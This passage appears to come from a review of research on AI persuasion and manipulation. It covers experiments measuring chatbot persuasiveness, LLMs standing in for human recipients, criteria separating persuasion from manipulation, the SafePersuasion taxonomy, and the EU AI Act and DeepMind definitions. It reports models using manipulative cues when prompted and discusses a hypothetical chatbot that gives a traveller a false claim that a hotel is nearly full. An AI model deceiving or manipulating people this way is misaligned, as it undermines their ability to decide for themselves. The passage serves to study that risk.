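A measured effect can mislead because it includes honest persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. The effect also depends on the comparison. The AI looked weaker against the supplement cards, which were unusually convincing, perhaps because they presented the arguments as reviews from other users. It also depends on the cutoff, which counts a move from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale as switching sides but not a move from 5 to 45.

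The setting may also exaggerate the effect of false claims. Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants in the policy experiments leave the browser window, because the charities they could donate to were fictitious. At home, a traveller who is told that a hotel is almost full could check another website and see that it still has plenty of rooms. Simon (2026) points to another limit of such experiments in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Researchers pay people to talk to the chatbot, whereas a persuader outside the laboratory first has to get someone's attention.

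### Simulated recipients

Simulated recipients are inexpensive and can't be harmed, but they are useful substitutes for people only if they respond as people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (August 2026), Chen and colleagues tested this with debates from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same post, with only one of the two having changed the poster's mind. Eight LLMs, including GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged each reply separately.

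The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, while random guessing would misjudge about half. Kappa between the models and the real posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. The task was hard because the models were given only one post from each poster, and another person would probably often guess wrong too. Some posters may also have changed their minds later in the exchange.

The errors also followed a pattern, which is a greater problem for research on techniques. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. Purely emotional replies changed 42% of posters' minds but only 24% of the models' judgements, although this comparison is imprecise because only about 60 replies were purely emotional. Still, a researcher who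 used these models to choose between an expert's endorsement and a moving story could easily choose the one people find less persuasive.

The result also depended on how the researchers framed the task. When asked to play the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted 37.6% of all replies and wrongly rejected 8.0%. When asked to predict the poster's reaction as an observer, it wrongly accepted 8.6% and wrongly rejected 38.2%. The total error was almost the same, but the model overestimated how often replies persuaded the poster under the first prompt and underestimated it under the second. Using several models would not solve the problem, since their judgments matched each other considerably more than they matched people's. Persuasive wording can also change how often models comply with requests.

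A simulated recipient can also affect the persuader's behaviour. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, the share of replies with manipulative cues was higher with simulated users than with real ones, rising from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was not. They attribute this mainly to differences between real and simulated users. But they could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would see its replies, which may explain part of the increase.

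Simulations are better suited to preparing a study, such as checking that a prompt produces the intended technique before people see the messages. As with experiments on people, researchers need a taxonomy only if they want to compare techniques. Before using simulations for that comparison, they should check that the models rank the techniques in the same order as people do.

### Telling persuasion from manipulation

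El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for herself. They acknowledge that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach, for example, might cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about his body in the same conversation.

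Writers on the subject use four main criteria, and none of them matches a technique.

**Deception** separates the two hotel replies most clearly, because the false one gives the traveller a wrong belief about how many rooms are left. But it is too narrow a test of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that someone can exploit a person's emotions without making that person believe anything false. A hotel could also release its rooms two at a time, so that "two rooms left" is always literally true. Simon usefully describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The traveller cannot inspect the booking system, so even an honest hotel is asking her to trust it.

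**Bypassing reason** covers influence that people don't notice. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish it from countering reason, in which a message arouses feelings that people notice but that go against their better judgement. A message saying that few rooms are left gives travellers a good reason to book soon if the shortage is real, but it could also frighten someone into taking a room she had already decided was too expensive. Whether it does depends partly on the traveller, so a coder can't tell from the message alone.

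**Harm** can come from the process of persuasion or from its outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that manipulation always does some harm to a person's autonomy, whatever she chooses. But the false reply might do no further damage if the traveller was about to book anyway, while the true one could lead her to book a non-refundable room just before her plans change. Rational persuasion can also end badly, as when someone follows good advice about a nutritious meal and serves the meal to a child with an unknown allergy. Researchers who judged only by outcomes would therefore condemn some honest advice and excuse some lies.

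**Covertness** is part of many definitions, though El-Sayed and colleagues note that the philosopher Michael Klenk disputes it. In the hotel reply, the chatbot openly urges the traveller to book, but it might be hiding how many rooms are really left, or that it mentions shortages only at hotels that pay it. Comparing its replies for different hotels would reveal that selectivity. Public ratings also suggest that covertness is a poor test on its own, since people see threats as the least hidden technique and the closest to coercion.

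A coder would need information that the scarcity label doesn't contain: the hotel's records to judge deception, the chatbot's instructions to judge what it was hiding, and the traveller's own account to judge how she decided.

### SafePersuasion

Some researchers nevertheless classify techniques as safe or unsafe. In *SafePersuasion*, Kong, Rahman and colleagues (2025) built a two-level taxonomy. The first level separates rational persuasion from manipulation, and the second identifies the specific technique. They applied it to 1,887 human-written comments from r/ChangeMyView.

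| Rational persuasion | Comments | Manipulation | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 723 | Negative emotional appeal | 418 |
| Persuasive inquiry (questions that prompt reflection) | 196 | Othering ("us" against "them") | 163 |
| Empirical evidence | 101 | Social conformity | 33 |
| Personal disclosure | 65 | Scarcity | 18 |
| Other | 80 | Authority appeal | 7 |
| | | Status quo bias | 3 |
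| | | Other | 80 |

This scheme always classes scarcity as manipulation, so it puts the honest hotel reply in the same category as the dishonest one. Quoting a cardiologist about heart disease would also be manipulation if the coder labelled it an authority appeal. Kong and colleagues left misinformation out of the taxonomy, so an invented statistic could count as empirical evidence, and therefore as rational persuasion.

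The scheme in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (Kong, 2025) links manipulation to mental shortcuts and rational persuasion to careful thought, a division based partly on Chaiken's model. But the same appeal can work through either, depending on the reader.

Two of the researchers labelled the comments, starting with six rounds of 50 and discussing their disagreements for one to three hours after each round. In the last two rounds they agreed on the broad type for 85% to 89% of comments, with a kappa of 0.69 to 0.71. They divided the remaining 1,700 comments between them, so most comments have only one person's label. The agreement is good for such a difficult distinction, but two outsiders using the same written definitions might agree less often.

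The researchers used LLMs to filter the forum's comments so they would have enough likely manipulation to study, and chose 1,100 of the comments the models flagged, so the proportions in the table do not show how common manipulation is on the forum. The annotators judged only 722 comments manipulative in total, so they must have rejected at least a third of the models' suggestions.

Kong and colleagues then tested three models that are now well out of date. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 assigned the right broad type to 75% of comments, Claude 3.5 Haiku to 73% and Llama 3.2 3B to 70%. Labelling every comment rational would have scored 62%.

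Identifying the manipulative techniques was harder. On the four with enough examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best accuracy, at 67%, but always answering "negative emotional appeal" would have scored 66%. Claude did recognise some of the other techniques, which that fixed answer would always miss. Newer models may do much better, but even a perfect score would show only that a model's labels matched the taxonomy, which classes every appeal to scarcity as manipulative.

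### What official definitions count

The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems. Under Article 5(1)(a), as Kong quotes it, a prohibited system has to meet all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
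- It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The rule depends on both technique and effect, and the wording "objective, or the effect" means that a harmful aim need not be proved. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later, according to Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. In the law firm DLA Piper's summary (2025), the guidelines do not require that a human intended to deceive, only that the system uses such techniques.

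The guidelines give examples but do not classify every persuasion technique as lawful or unlawful. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* mentions images that flash by too quickly to notice. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative" if it does not subvert people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities.

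Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but according to DLA Piper, the system should also explain its objectives and how it works. This requirement could matter a lot in practice, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved their chatbot's effect by showing people its goal and methods. The requirement also distinguishes the guidelines from SafePersuasion, which treats negative emotional appeals as manipulation no matter how open the persuader is.

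Google DeepMind's definition focuses on effect. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities it watches for in its most advanced models. The new threshold, as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts". Akbulut and colleagues at the company describe in more detail the tests behind its published results for Gemini 3 Pro. These tests are broader than the threshold because they count techniques as well as effects.

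| Rule or test | Technique | Intent | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | sufficient for one condition, but not essential | a changed decision, and actual or likely significant harm |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | no list | possible misuse | large, systematic changes in beliefs and behaviour |
| Akbulut and colleagues | eight cues | varied through the prompt | changes in beliefs, commitments and spending |
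| Kowal and colleagues | no list | apparent goal of the message | none |
| Kong and colleagues | ten techniques | none | none |

The false hotel reply is deceptive and could lead a traveller to book a room she would not otherwise have booked. It would probably still fall outside Article 5(1)(a), because an overpriced night is rarely a significant harm, though other laws, such as consumer protection rules, could apply. Article 5(1)(a) might apply if a chatbot repeated the claim to millions of people, since Arthur Cox lists scale and cumulative effects as factors in judging harm. Google DeepMind's threshold would be even less likely to apply, because a hotel booking is hardly a high-stakes context.
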